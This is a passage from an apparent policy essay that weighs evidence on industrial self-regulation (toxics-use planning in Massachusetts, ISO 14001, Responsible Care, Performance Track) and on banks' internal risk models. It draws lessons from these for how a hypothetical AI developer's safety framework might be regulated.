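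It is also hard to separate the effect of planning from that of the help that came with it. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, used adoption dates to study state programmes of technical assistance, education, grants, awards, filing fees and fines for not reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 facilities from 1988 to 2003 and found that these programmes, not counting planning duties, reduced annual releases by 11 to 15%. In a state that introduced advice and planning together, some of the apparent effect of planning may come from the advice. But Bui and Kapon also found that information spread between states through industry networks. If plants in states without planning laws copied what plants elsewhere had learned from planning, Bennear's comparison would understate the effect of those laws.

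Plants report their own releases, so the figures can rise because a company measures more carefully or fall because it expects nobody to check, even when actual pollution changes in the opposite direction. Bui and Kapon found that facilities responded to fees and fines only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. They also found errors in how the federal database marks chemicals that the Clean Air Act already regulates, and those chemicals make up about half of all releases by weight. A study that relies on these labels may attribute reductions to a planning law when they came from ordinary pollution limits.

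Despite these problems, Bennear's result is good evidence that planning laws reduced pollution. A difference across 31,000 plants is much harder to explain away than a set of success stories, and the increase in source reduction is what we would expect if the plans caused some of the drop in pollution. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because a few very large polluters can strongly affect an average measured in pounds.

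Planning seems to become less useful with repetition. Massey's respondents found it most useful in the first two planning cycles, or roughly the first four years, though most still occasionally found useful options after that. This fits the idea that planning helps factories find cheap improvements, because a factory can find each one only once.

### What happened to chemical use in Massachusetts

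Reported chemical use in Massachusetts fell from 1.2 billion pounds in 1990 to 564 million in 2023. These totals reflect both real reductions and changes in who had to report what. In 2007, the state raised the reporting threshold for some chemicals, and the number of reports fell by about a quarter. In 2008, it lowered the threshold for the solvent trichloroethylene, and the number of facilities reporting it rose from 9 to 27. That number had fallen to six by 2023.

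MassDEP therefore also follows a core group of industries and chemicals whose reporting rules have not changed since 2007. It divides each quantity by an index of production, because a factory that makes more goods will normally use more chemicals. These are the core group's results from 2007 to 2023, a period in which production rose by 54%:

| Quantity | Reported change | Change after adjusting for production |
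|---|---|---|
| Chemical use | −52% | −69% |
| Waste before treatment | −25% | −52% |
| Releases on site | −73% | −83% |
| Transfers off site | +9% | −28% |

Adjusting for production can also make progress look smaller. Massey reports that an earlier core group's use of toxic chemicals fell by 37% between 2000 and 2008, but production also fell, so the adjusted reduction was 20%.

Even the adjusted figures for 2007 to 2023 probably overstate the progress. One company, Styrolution, accounted for over a quarter of the use reported in 2007 and stopped operating in the state in 2014. Without Styrolution, reported use would have fallen by at most about 36%. MassDEP notes the closure and plots a separate line that excludes the company, but its headline figure of 69% includes it. Adjusting for production doesn't seem to correct for the closure, because reported use fell by 35% between 2013 and 2015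 while the production index fell by only 10%. The adjusted series therefore appears to count much of the closure as progress.

Each year's figure in the index is also calculated from the previous year's, using ratios that the companies report. If they overstated growth by one percentage point a year, the index would be about 17% too high after sixteen years.

Massey cites a 2004 study by O'Rourke and Lee, who expected progress to plateau once every company willing to innovate had done so and the rest kept filing plans without acting on them. Reported use in the core group fell by only 6% between 2015 and 2022, which looks like a plateau, but the adjusted figure fell by 30%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how reliable the index used for the adjustment is.

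Releases fell much faster than use, but their decline is weaker evidence of the Act's effect because federal pollution rules were also reducing them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency reports that releases across the country fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022 (EPA, 2024). The state's figures can't be used to estimate how much of the decline in Massachusetts would have happened anyway, and Bennear's comparison remains the better guide to that.

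### Irrelevance, distortion and capture

If Bennear is right, the planning laws had an effect overall, but they probably made no difference at some factories. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed Massachusetts planners for a 2001 study that Massey summarises. Some planners led real changes, while others resisted and did not promote real reductions. Campbell and Levenstein partly blamed the state for not setting clear quality standards for plans.

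There is less evidence on whether the laws distorted factories' choices. Counting chemicals by the pound could encourage a factory to start with a less dangerous chemical that it used in bulk, and in 2001 MassPIRG argued that progress on the most toxic substances was too slow. Amendments in 2006 addressed part of this problem by requiring officials to single out more hazardous chemicals and lower their reporting thresholds. Another risk is that a substitute may be worse for the workers who handle it. A 2000 study of published cases, also summarised by Massey, found that almost half mentioned better worker health and safety, but that companies had seldom made this an explicit aim. New hazards were therefore possible, but the study did not show that any had appeared.

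Regulatory capture is the hardest problem to judge. Industry entered the negotiations to avoid bans, and the resulting law lets companies ignore their own plans. But that clause also has an independent justification, because companies have less reason to look for ways to cut toxic chemicals if they must adopt every one they find. Industry also accepted fees and public reporting, and the campaigners agreed to the deal, so the law looks more like a compromise than a product of capture. The certification of plans is more worrying, because the planner who must approve a company's plan is either its employee or a consultant it has chosen.

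### What carries over to AI

If a law like this one applied to Larch, the company would have to study how its model could help someone make a pathogen, list possible safeguards with their costs, and get a certified planner to approve the document. It would not have to adopt any of the safeguards.

Larch would probably act on some of what it found. Better security for the model's weights protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public. The biology filter, by contrast, costs money to build and run, will sometimes refuse legitimate researchers, and may delay a release for testing while competitors go ahead. Most of its benefit goes to people who will never be customers. Managers might still choose the filter out of conscience or concern for the company's reputation, but the Massachusetts experience gives little reason to expect that a duty to plan would be enough. Even for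 factories, many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise thought the biggest environmental improvements needed large investments or different business strategies, and doubted that planning rules alone could bring these about.

Legislators could require Larch to follow its plan, but this would weaken its incentive to look for dangers. The Massachusetts rule that managers must ask all employees for suggestions does not have this drawback. It would be easy to copy, and Larch's engineers are likely to know about problems that its compliance staff have missed.

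A similar law for frontier AI developers would be much harder to evaluate than the planning laws. Factories release chemicals every year, and even accidents at chemical plants are common enough to study statistically. Coglianese and Nash describe Paul Kleindorfer's research on nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. But there are only a few frontier developers, and the event that legislators fear most may never have happened. Developers also tend to sell the same model everywhere, so a law in one state would affect users in every state and leave no good comparison group.

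Counting smaller incidents would help only if they had the same causes as the large ones. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* discusses this problem for offshore oil platforms, where reducing common worker injuries may do little to reduce the risk of an explosion or capsizing. Similarly, a law might lead Larch to make its chatbot give fewer wrong medical answers without changing the risk from pathogens.

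That leaves tests of what the models can do, but their results are hard to compare over time. MassDEP could track the same chemicals under the same rules for sixteen years. Larch could repeat its biology test on each new model, but once volunteers using the model nearly always succeed, the test cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous.

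## Certified environmental management systems

The Massachusetts law could require a factory to write a plan but not to follow it. Since the 1990s, companies have been able to hire an outside auditor to certify that they make plans, carry them out and check the results. The main standard for this is ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched in 1996. Adoption is voluntary, and more than 670,000 organisations hold a certificate, according to CSQA's *The new ISO 14001:2026 has been published*. An AI developer's safety framework is also a management system, so it matters whether certified systems have changed what companies do.

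### What a certificate attests

The standard follows a cycle called plan, do, check, act, in which "act" means correcting what went wrong. Managers at a paper mill, for example, list the ways the mill affects its surroundings and the laws that apply to it. They use their own criteria to decide which effects are significant, then set objectives, such as cutting the solids the mill discharges into a river by 5% in a year. They put someone in charge, train the staff and install a settling tank. Then they test the water, check whether the mill is obeying the law and carry out an internal audit. If the solids have fallen by only 2%, senior managers review the result and decide what to change, and the cycle starts again.

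An auditor who certifies the mill confirms that it has such a system and that the system meets the standard. The mill chooses the 5% target itself. A neighbouring mill could set a 1% target, pollute more and hold the same certificate. ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2015), the edition in force until April 2026, sets no performance criteria and states that adopting it does not guarantee the best environmental outcome.

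A certificate doesn't show that the mill obeys the law either. Managers must commit to obeying it and check whether they do. But Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, point out that companies with poor records can join and need not show better compliance to stay certified. The public learns little because the company can keep its audit results private, though it must make its environmental policy available. The company also chooses its own certifier (Nemati, 2019).

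The 2026 edition has stricter rules for internal audits and management reviews and puts more weight on measurable results, though ISO says the standard's purpose is unchanged. One aim of the revision was to limit new requirements, according to *ISO 14001 revision*, by the certifier DNV.

In 2023, ISO published a similar standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under it. If Larch had such a certificate, customers would know that the company had a procedure for assessing risks and reviewed it regularly, but not whether a doubled success rate was a sensible threshold for its biology test.

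### The European scheme and Orts's case for it

The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), which opened to companies in 1995, uses much the same cycle but makes more of it public. A company must publish an environmental statement with figures on matters such as emissions and waste, and an accredited verifier must check it. A public body then registers the site and can remove it from the register if it breaks environmental law.

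Eric Orts, an American legal scholar, presented EMAS as a working model of Teubner's theory in *Reflexive Environmental Law* (1995). Orts argued that American environmental law had grown so detailed that adding more commands would achieve less and less. Markets in pollution permits were more flexible, but officials still had to decide how much pollution to allow. Under EMAS, companies set their own targets, and managers had to examine their own performance and publish the results, so that neighbours, customers and investors could respond. Orts wanted the United States to adopt something similar alongside its existing rules.

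This was a prediction, since the scheme had barely begun, and its weak point was that companies could decline the publicity. An early draft of the scheme would have made audits compulsory in some sectors, but industry objected and the final version was voluntary. EMAS now has roughly 4,000 registered organisations. ISO 14001 has more, partly because companies all over the world recognise its certificate, but many European companies also chose ISO 14001, which did not require a public statement. Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) warned that ISO 14001 was never intended as a policy instrument, and that without transparency and accountability it could do harm.

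### Do certified plants behave better?

Comparing certified plants with uncertified ones can misstate the effect of certification. If well-run plants are more likely to seek certificates, they will have better records even if certification does nothing. The comparison will understate the effect if plants seek certificates to repair damaged reputations.

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent in breach of air pollution rules, and estimated it in two steps. The first predicts whether a plant joins, from its size, emissions, earlier compliance, past inspections and surroundings. The second is roughly

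share of time in breach = *a* + *b* × (other factors) + *d* × (certified) + *e*

where *d* is the effect of certification and *e* stands for everything the researchers could not measure. The danger is that something in *e*, such as a careless manager, also affects whether the plant joins. Suppose two plants look alike on paper and the first step rates both as unlikely to join, but one joins anyway. Something unmeasured must have pushed it, and the model estimates whether such hidden factors also go with more breaches. It found that they did, so it compares certified plants with a worse record than the average plant's.

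On this estimate, certification cut the time a plant spent in breach by 7.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 14 points. Potoski and Prakash put the reduction at about 25 days a year.

The unadjusted averages show almost none of this benefit. The paper reports that certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of four days a year. Even this difference is doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which is impossible if the 96% of plants without certificates averaged 12.5%. The numbers would fit if the two labels were swapped, which would mean certified plants did slightly worse. Either way, most of the estimated benefit comes from adjusting for which plants got certified, so I would treat the study as moderate evidence that certification improved compliance.

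Less time in breach does not necessarily mean less pollution, since the air rules mostly governed equipment and procedures. Studies of pollution itself are less encouraging. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with a management system and 50 without one over 12 years. After accounting for improvements made before adoption, it found no statistically significant differences in environmental performance, though groups of that size could miss a modest effect. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant certifies but should not otherwise affect its pollution. Among American makers of transport equipment, they found a significant reduction in toxic releases for the 10% with the highest releases.

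The results are mixed partly because certified plants differ in how far they follow the standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011) separated plants by the quality of their implementation. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, certified plants that had put little time or money into their systems performed no differently from uncertified ones, while those that implemented the standard well performed better. This explains why the average effect across all certified plants can be near zero, but the selection problem remains, because the managers who take a standard seriously may be the ones who would have cut pollution anyway.

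Outside pressure seems to affect how seriously certified companies take the standards. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose their level of compliance based on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.

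### Inside nine certified factories

Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, looked at what staff did between audits at nine Canadian plants, including paper mills, a mine and an aluminium smelter. The study drew on 82 interviews with managers, environmental specialists and other employees.

About 80% of those interviewed could not describe their plant's environmental policy or objectives even in outline. One environmental manager could not remember the objectives despite asking other people about them during internal audits. At most of the plants, staff rarely opened the manuals except when an audit was coming. An employee at a car parts factory recalled getting training two or three days before the certifier arrived. Boiral compares the preparations to students going over their notes before a final exam.

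There were some real benefits. Senior executives at one paper mill began to look into environmental problems they had rarely examined before, and some plants improved their emergency plans. A lumber company cut its use of chemical products by 73% through programmes it introduced along with the standard.

Boiral had no uncertified plants for comparison, but could check whether an improvement had begun before certification or had some other cause. A magnesium producer had cut its main water pollutants by about 98% over ten years, but the work started long before ISO 14001 existed. Managers at a bus manufacturer credited the standard with reductions in spills and waste that came from a fall in production. At the aluminium smelter, specialists said certification had reduced the plant's impact, but its main pollutants per tonne of metal had been falling before certification and rose afterwards.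 Nine plants are too few to show how common such cases are, but they show that a factory can pass its audits while its most important results get worse, which is the form of irrelevance called decoupling.

An employee at a paper mill also told interviewers that if nobody sees a spill, "we hide it and don't talk about it", because reporting one means paperwork. In this small example of distortion, a procedure meant to reveal problems gave workers a reason to hide them. At Larch, requiring a long form for every odd test result could have the same effect.

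Companies might also avoid audits for fear that regulators will punish them for what the auditors find. Potoski and Prakash compared states that protect the findings of companies' own audits with states that do not. Plants in the protective states were not detectably more likely to get certified, so this fear does not seem to have deterred many plants from certification.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without outside auditors. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes, such as those on pollution prevention and plant safety, and reported on their own progress. The association could expel a company that fell short,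 but for years it expelled nobody.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members had polluted more before joining, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that, without explicit sanctions, some companies had benefited from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it. In 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that between 1988 and 2001 members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

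The same two economists found the opposite for accidents, which Responsible Care appeared to reduce by roughly two-thirds between 1988 and 2010. The difference makes sense if companies mainly keep the promises that also benefit them, since an explosion can destroy a company's own plant. However, the accident study covers several years after the American association began requiring outside certification in the early 2000s, so the auditors may have caused some of the improvement.

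Sanctions can also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that Responsible Care had attracted the dirtier companies in its industry, while a forestry programme that did expel members had attracted cleaner ones.

### When companies kept their promises

The Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent a repeat. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, uses data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to examine under what conditions companies that commit to doing this follow through.

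Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records. Regular inspections give a manager a lasting reason to keep the system working, whereas a manager who signs up to escape a penalty threatened against her company has already achieved that by signing.

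Regulators do not inspect plants at random, which weakens the evidence. But they tend to inspect the plants they trust least, which should make close surveillance look less effective than it is. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

### Performance Track

In 2000, the Environmental Protection Agency began to reward companies for good management through a programme called Performance Track. To join, a facility had to have an environmental management system and a good compliance record, and to promise improvements beyond what the law required. It reported its own progress each year. In return it got public recognition, relief from some administrative rules and a lower priority for routine inspections.

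If Short and Toffel are right, the last reward was a mistake, because it reduced the surveillance that made companies keep their promises. State officials had been more cautious about ISO 14001. One in Wisconsin called it the "gold standard" of such systems, but told Potoski and Prakash that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass.

The agency described members as top environmental performers, but had trouble showing it. In 2007, its inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. Coglianese and Nash, who studied the programme for years, found no good evidence that members outperformed similar facilities outside it (*Performance Track's Postmortem*, 2014). Members stood out more for their interest in dealing with government and community groups. A facility that likes publicity will apply for an award, and the agency could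 see that a facility had applied much more easily than it could compare a brewery's pollution with a computer factory's.

The agency closed Performance Track in 2009, when the programme had more than 500 members. By then the agency was suffering from a mild form of capture. It had called the programme its flagship, so it counted every new member as a success, and checking members' figures closely could only embarrass it. Like the judges in Edelman's account, it came to treat having a system as a sign of good performance. A government that supervised AI developers more lightly because they had impressive safety frameworks would run the same risk.

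### From volunteers to legal duties

Making these systems compulsory would remove one of the main reasons they may work. Potoski and Prakash think companies adopt ISO 14001, which could initially cost more than $100,000 per plant, largely because the certificate sets them apart from competitors. They note that it does little to distinguish a company once every company has one. A compulsory system therefore needs penalties or inspections to replace that incentive.

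A legal requirement would also bring in companies that had chosen to stay out. Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers suggests that these companies would be the hardest to change. Potoski and Prakash found a slightly smaller benefit among plants with perfect records than in their full sample, which would suggest that plants with worse records improve more, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

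Boiral's plants are probably a better guide than most certified companies to how firms would respond to a legal duty, because in eight of the nine the push to certify came from head office. Six of those eight treated the standard largely as a formality. In the other two, a paper mill and the lumber company, managers had consulted employees, and staff took the system more seriously.

On the other hand, the failure of Responsible Care is weak evidence about how a law with real penalties would work. A legislature can fine companies for breaking their commitments, make them publish results they would prefer to keep private, and stop them from choosing their own auditors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

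All the American evidence comes from plants that already had to obey detailed pollution laws. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if those laws were weaker. An inspector who found a certified plant in breach of the Clean Air Act was applying a rule that the plant's managers had not written. Larch's inspector would have no such rule to apply if the only standard were the framework Larch wrote for itself.

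## Banks' own risk models and the supervisors who relied on them

Since 2007, regulators in many countries have let large banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and have based the banks' legal obligations on those estimates. This resembles a framework law for AI, because in both cases the company that creates the risk also assesses it. But some borrowers default every year, so researchers could later compare the banks' estimates with what happened.

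### Why regulators used the banks' estimates

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest is capital, which shareholders put up and which absorbs losses first. A bank that has lent €100 million and funded €8 million of that with capital can lose €8 million before its creditors lose anything. Shareholders would often prefer to put up less, because governments insure deposits and tend to rescue big banks, so shareholders keep the profits from risky lending while other people bear part of the losses. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of capital that banks must have.

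The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that agrees on common standards, set its first minimum capital requirement in 1988. Officials assigned each type of asset a fixed risk weight, and a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its weighted assets. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan required €8 of capital whether it went to a thriving manufacturer or a struggling one. Because the struggling firm paid more interest, banks had a reason to prefer lending to it.

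Basel II, published by the committee in 2004, tied capital to the risk of each loan. Officials did not know thousands of borrowers well enough to judge that risk, but the banks did. Coglianese and Lazer use the same reasoning to defend requiring companies to plan. Banks could keep the fixed weights or apply to use their own models under the internal ratings-based approach.

Officials had to approve each model. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*). The condition was sensible, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers loses money and so wants an accurate model. But once officials had approved the model, a low estimate of risk also reduced the capital the bank had to hold.

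### One loan at two estimates

For a loan to a large company, the formula is

*K* = [*LGD* × *N*((*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD* × *LGD*] × (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5 × *b*)

where

- *K* is the capital required for each euro lent;
- *PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year;
- *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if that happens;
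- *M* is the loan's maturity in years;
- *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and *G* is its inverse;
- *R* = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × *PD*) measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together (the official text includes a divisor so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference);
- *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)² sets how much extra capital longer loans need.

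The risk weight is 12.5 × *K*, because 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%.

The term with *N* is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Multiplying it by *LGD* gives the bank's loss in that year. The formula then subtracts the average loss, *PD* × *LGD*, which the bank should cover from interest and reserves. It also adjusts for maturity.

Suppose a bank lends €10 million for 2.5 years and would lose 45% of it if the borrower defaulted. One analyst puts the chance of default at 1% and another at 0.5%.

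| Step | *PD* of 1% | *PD* of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Share defaulting in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year beyond the average | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Multiplier for maturity | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| *K* | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital for the loan | €739,000 | €557,000 |

The lower estimate cuts the capital the bank must hold by a quarter, or about €182,000, although the borrower is the same. (Basel II also scaled up the total by 6%, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The reduction is largest for safe borrowers. Lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight by 23 percentage points, whereas lowering it from 5% to 4.5% cuts the risk weight by only 5.

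An official would have trouble checking the estimate. The company will most likely repay whether its true chance of default is 1% or 0.5%, so the repayment of one loan would not show which analyst was right.

### What German banks reported

Behn and colleagues could check the estimates because they had records of tens of thousands of loans a year from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 chose to use their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, a bank's default estimates set its capital requirement for some loans, while the estimates it reported for other loans had no effect on capital.

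This made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. A toolmaker might borrow from two banks, one already using its model to set capital for the loan and the other still waiting for approval. Estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower where they determined capital. They should have been about equal on average, because both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year.

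The banks' estimates of default probability were also too low for loans under the models. They averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1 and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. For the other loans, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements, the same banks were accurate or slightly cautious. Their average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9 and 2.6% of the loans defaulted each year.

The gap was widest among the borrowers that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of all loans assessed with the models by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest-looking quarter of loans accounted for €24.4 billion of the increase.

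The approved models ranked borrowers by risk somewhat better than the others did, and the firms they rated as riskier were more likely to default. An official who tested how well a model told good borrowers from bad ones would have been impressed, because the approved models were wrong only about the level of default risk.

It is less clear how the estimates became too low. The bias appeared in new loans. Estimates for existing loans did not drop when the loans moved under an approved model, and officials would probably have noticed a drop. By 2010, banks had underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about one percentage point more than on loans made in the year before. Loans outside the models showed no such difference. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions that no formula captures, such as doubts about a firm's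 managers.

If so, the rule distorted the measurement it depended on. The rule also helped the largest banks, the only ones that could afford the models. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks.

### Thin capital and low estimates

Large loans often come from a group of banks, and since 2009 American regulators have collected each big bank's risk estimate for the loans it shares. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate reported for that loan.

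Some banks were consistently optimistic and others consistently pessimistic, with average estimates ranging from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with default estimates 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and those with ample capital reached about one percentage point.

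Plosser and Santos show that, for a typical loan in their sample, lowering the estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight from about 90% to 75%, which reduces the capital required by a sixth. However, they compared banks' estimates only with one another and not with later defaults, so the study can't establish whether the optimistic banks were wrong.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied trading instead of lending because estimates of trading risk can be checked against actual losses sooner. Each day, a bank reports its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators set the bank's required capital as a multiple of this figure, so reporting a lower figure saves the bank money. If the bank reports accurately, its losses should exceed the figure an average of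 0.63 times in a quarter with 63 trading days, however risky its trades are.

Large American, Canadian and European banks averaged 0.09 breaches per quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The average for the whole period from 2002 to 2013, based on 497 quarterly observations, was 0.54, which would look acceptable on its own. Turbulent markets explain part of the rise, so the researchers compared banks in the same quarter and each bank with itself at other times. When a bank's capital was lower by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

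The trading rules also penalized bad estimates, which gave the researchers another test. A bank with up to four breaches in a year kept the lowest capital multiple. At five, it faced a higher multiple and closer scrutiny. A bank therefore had a strong reason to be careful at four breaches, and less reason at five, when it had already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below it. Banks with five breaches may have had slightly worse models than banks with four, or more exposure to market turmoil, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap.

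### Bias and honest disagreement

Two competent analysts can disagree about a borrower because one uses ten years of data and the other five, or because one has heard that the firm's biggest customer is leaving. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks found that their default estimates for shared loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently on one side of the median, as one would expect if the disagreement were honest. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes differences between banks' estimates to their credit models, their incentives and their access to private information.

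Honest errors in a bank's risk estimates should not depend on what the estimates are used for or how much capital the bank has. A German bank with a poor method would also have misjudged borrowers outside its approved portfolios. In all three studies, however, the bias depended on the bank's capital, and it reversed among the German loans from banks with the most capital.

Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, in case bold bankers both hold less capital and see less danger. They found that a bank's risk estimates fell, relative to other banks' estimates, when its capital was low. The link with capital was stronger for privately held borrowers, whose risk is harder to check against public information. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, so those banks seem to have known things about their borrowers that they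 left out of their reports.

The German banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer (8.8%) than on the others (7.9%). This suggests the bankers knew those loans were riskier than reported, because bankers who had fooled themselves would have charged too little. But the researchers had to infer these rates for a small part of the sample, and a bank may charge more because the customer cannot borrow elsewhere.

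Two studies use the shape of the capital formula to explain conflicting results, so neither result gives that explanation much support. Behn and colleagues found the most under-reporting among the safest borrowers, and reasoned that a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found that banks with thin capital lowered their risk estimates most for risky borrowers, and reasoned that a bank needs a bigger cut there to save the same amount. The results may conflict partly because the studies measured bias differently.

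Errors can also consistently favour banks without anyone reporting a number they disbelieve. If three banks assess the toolmaker and one is too optimistic, that bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so only its mistaken estimate reaches the regulator. Or a bank might develop several defensible models and submit the one that requires the least capital. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out such cases, and they say their paper is not about outright fraud.

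There is strong evidence that the banks' estimates were biased in their favour, but the evidence that particular people knew this is weaker and rests mostly on interest rates. A regulator can act on the bias without establishing who knew, because the capital shortfall is the same either way.

German officials did not act in time. They reviewed models one at a time, so each review covered too few defaults to reveal a pattern, and they could not see the interest rates the banks charged. Behn and colleagues think the facts are consistent with supervisors who were either naive or captured. But even naive supervisors would have been captured in a sense, because they were judging risk with tools the banks had built.

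### The SEC's voluntary programme

The United States relied even more heavily on companies' own models when it began to supervise its big investment banks, which traded securities and arranged deals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated these firms' brokerage businesses but had no legal authority over the parent companies. In 2004, it created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, through which it came to supervise Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley directly.

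Investment banks had two reasons to join the SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entity program, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). A member could use its own mathematical models to calculate its brokerage's capital, which let it hold less capital than the ordinary method required. The European Union had also threatened to restrict the European business of any firm whose parent had no supervisor at home. In return, the parent company agreed to inspections and regular reports, and to keep its capital above 10% of its risk-weighted assets.

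The SEC had about 13 people to monitor the firms, with a team of three for each firm, and seven more to inspect them. The programme employed about 25 people in all, while Lehman Brothers alone had more than 25,000 employees.

In March 2008, lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and within a week it had to sell itself to JP Morgan with emergency support from the Federal Reserve. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the capital and liquidity requirements of the SEC's programme throughout. The programme assumed that a firm in trouble might be unable to borrow without collateral for a year, but could still borrow against good securities. In March, lenders refused to lend even against good securities. The SEC argued that no regulatory model anywhere had allowed for this.

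The Inspector General agreed that the requirements were in doubt, but also found that SEC staff had seen many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses and done little about them. Staff knew that the firm held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, and made no effort to reduce those holdings. They also knew that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, sat close to the traders they were meant to check, and had not updated important models. The SEC had admitted four of the five firms to the program before it finished inspecting them. It also let the firms' internal auditors do work on risk controls that its rule reserved for outside auditors, which is even worse than the ritual checking that Michael Power described.

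Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 3% fall in their value would have wiped it out. It could still report a capital ratio above 10% because that ratio divided capital by risk-weighted assets, and the weights counted many assets at less than their full value. If both measures counted capital in the same way, the firm's average risk weight must have been below about 30%. Albert Kyle, an economist hired by the Inspector General, found no sign that officials had pressed the firm to raise capital before March 2008. They behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the ratio stayed above 10%. They had come to accept the firm's modelled ratio as the definition of safety, and regulatory capture can happen in this way without any lobbying.

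The Inspector General did not claim that weak supervision had caused the collapse. By late September, Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The programme had no firms left to supervise, and the SEC closed it. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Christopher Cox concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms that could leave at will had less reason to take their supervisor seriously.

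This explanation is partly right, but it also suits the SEC by shifting blame to Congress. The SEC could not force a firm to join, but it could have completed its inspections before admitting one. German supervisors also missed the problem, even though they had full legal powers over banks that could not leave.

### Why watching the controls was not enough

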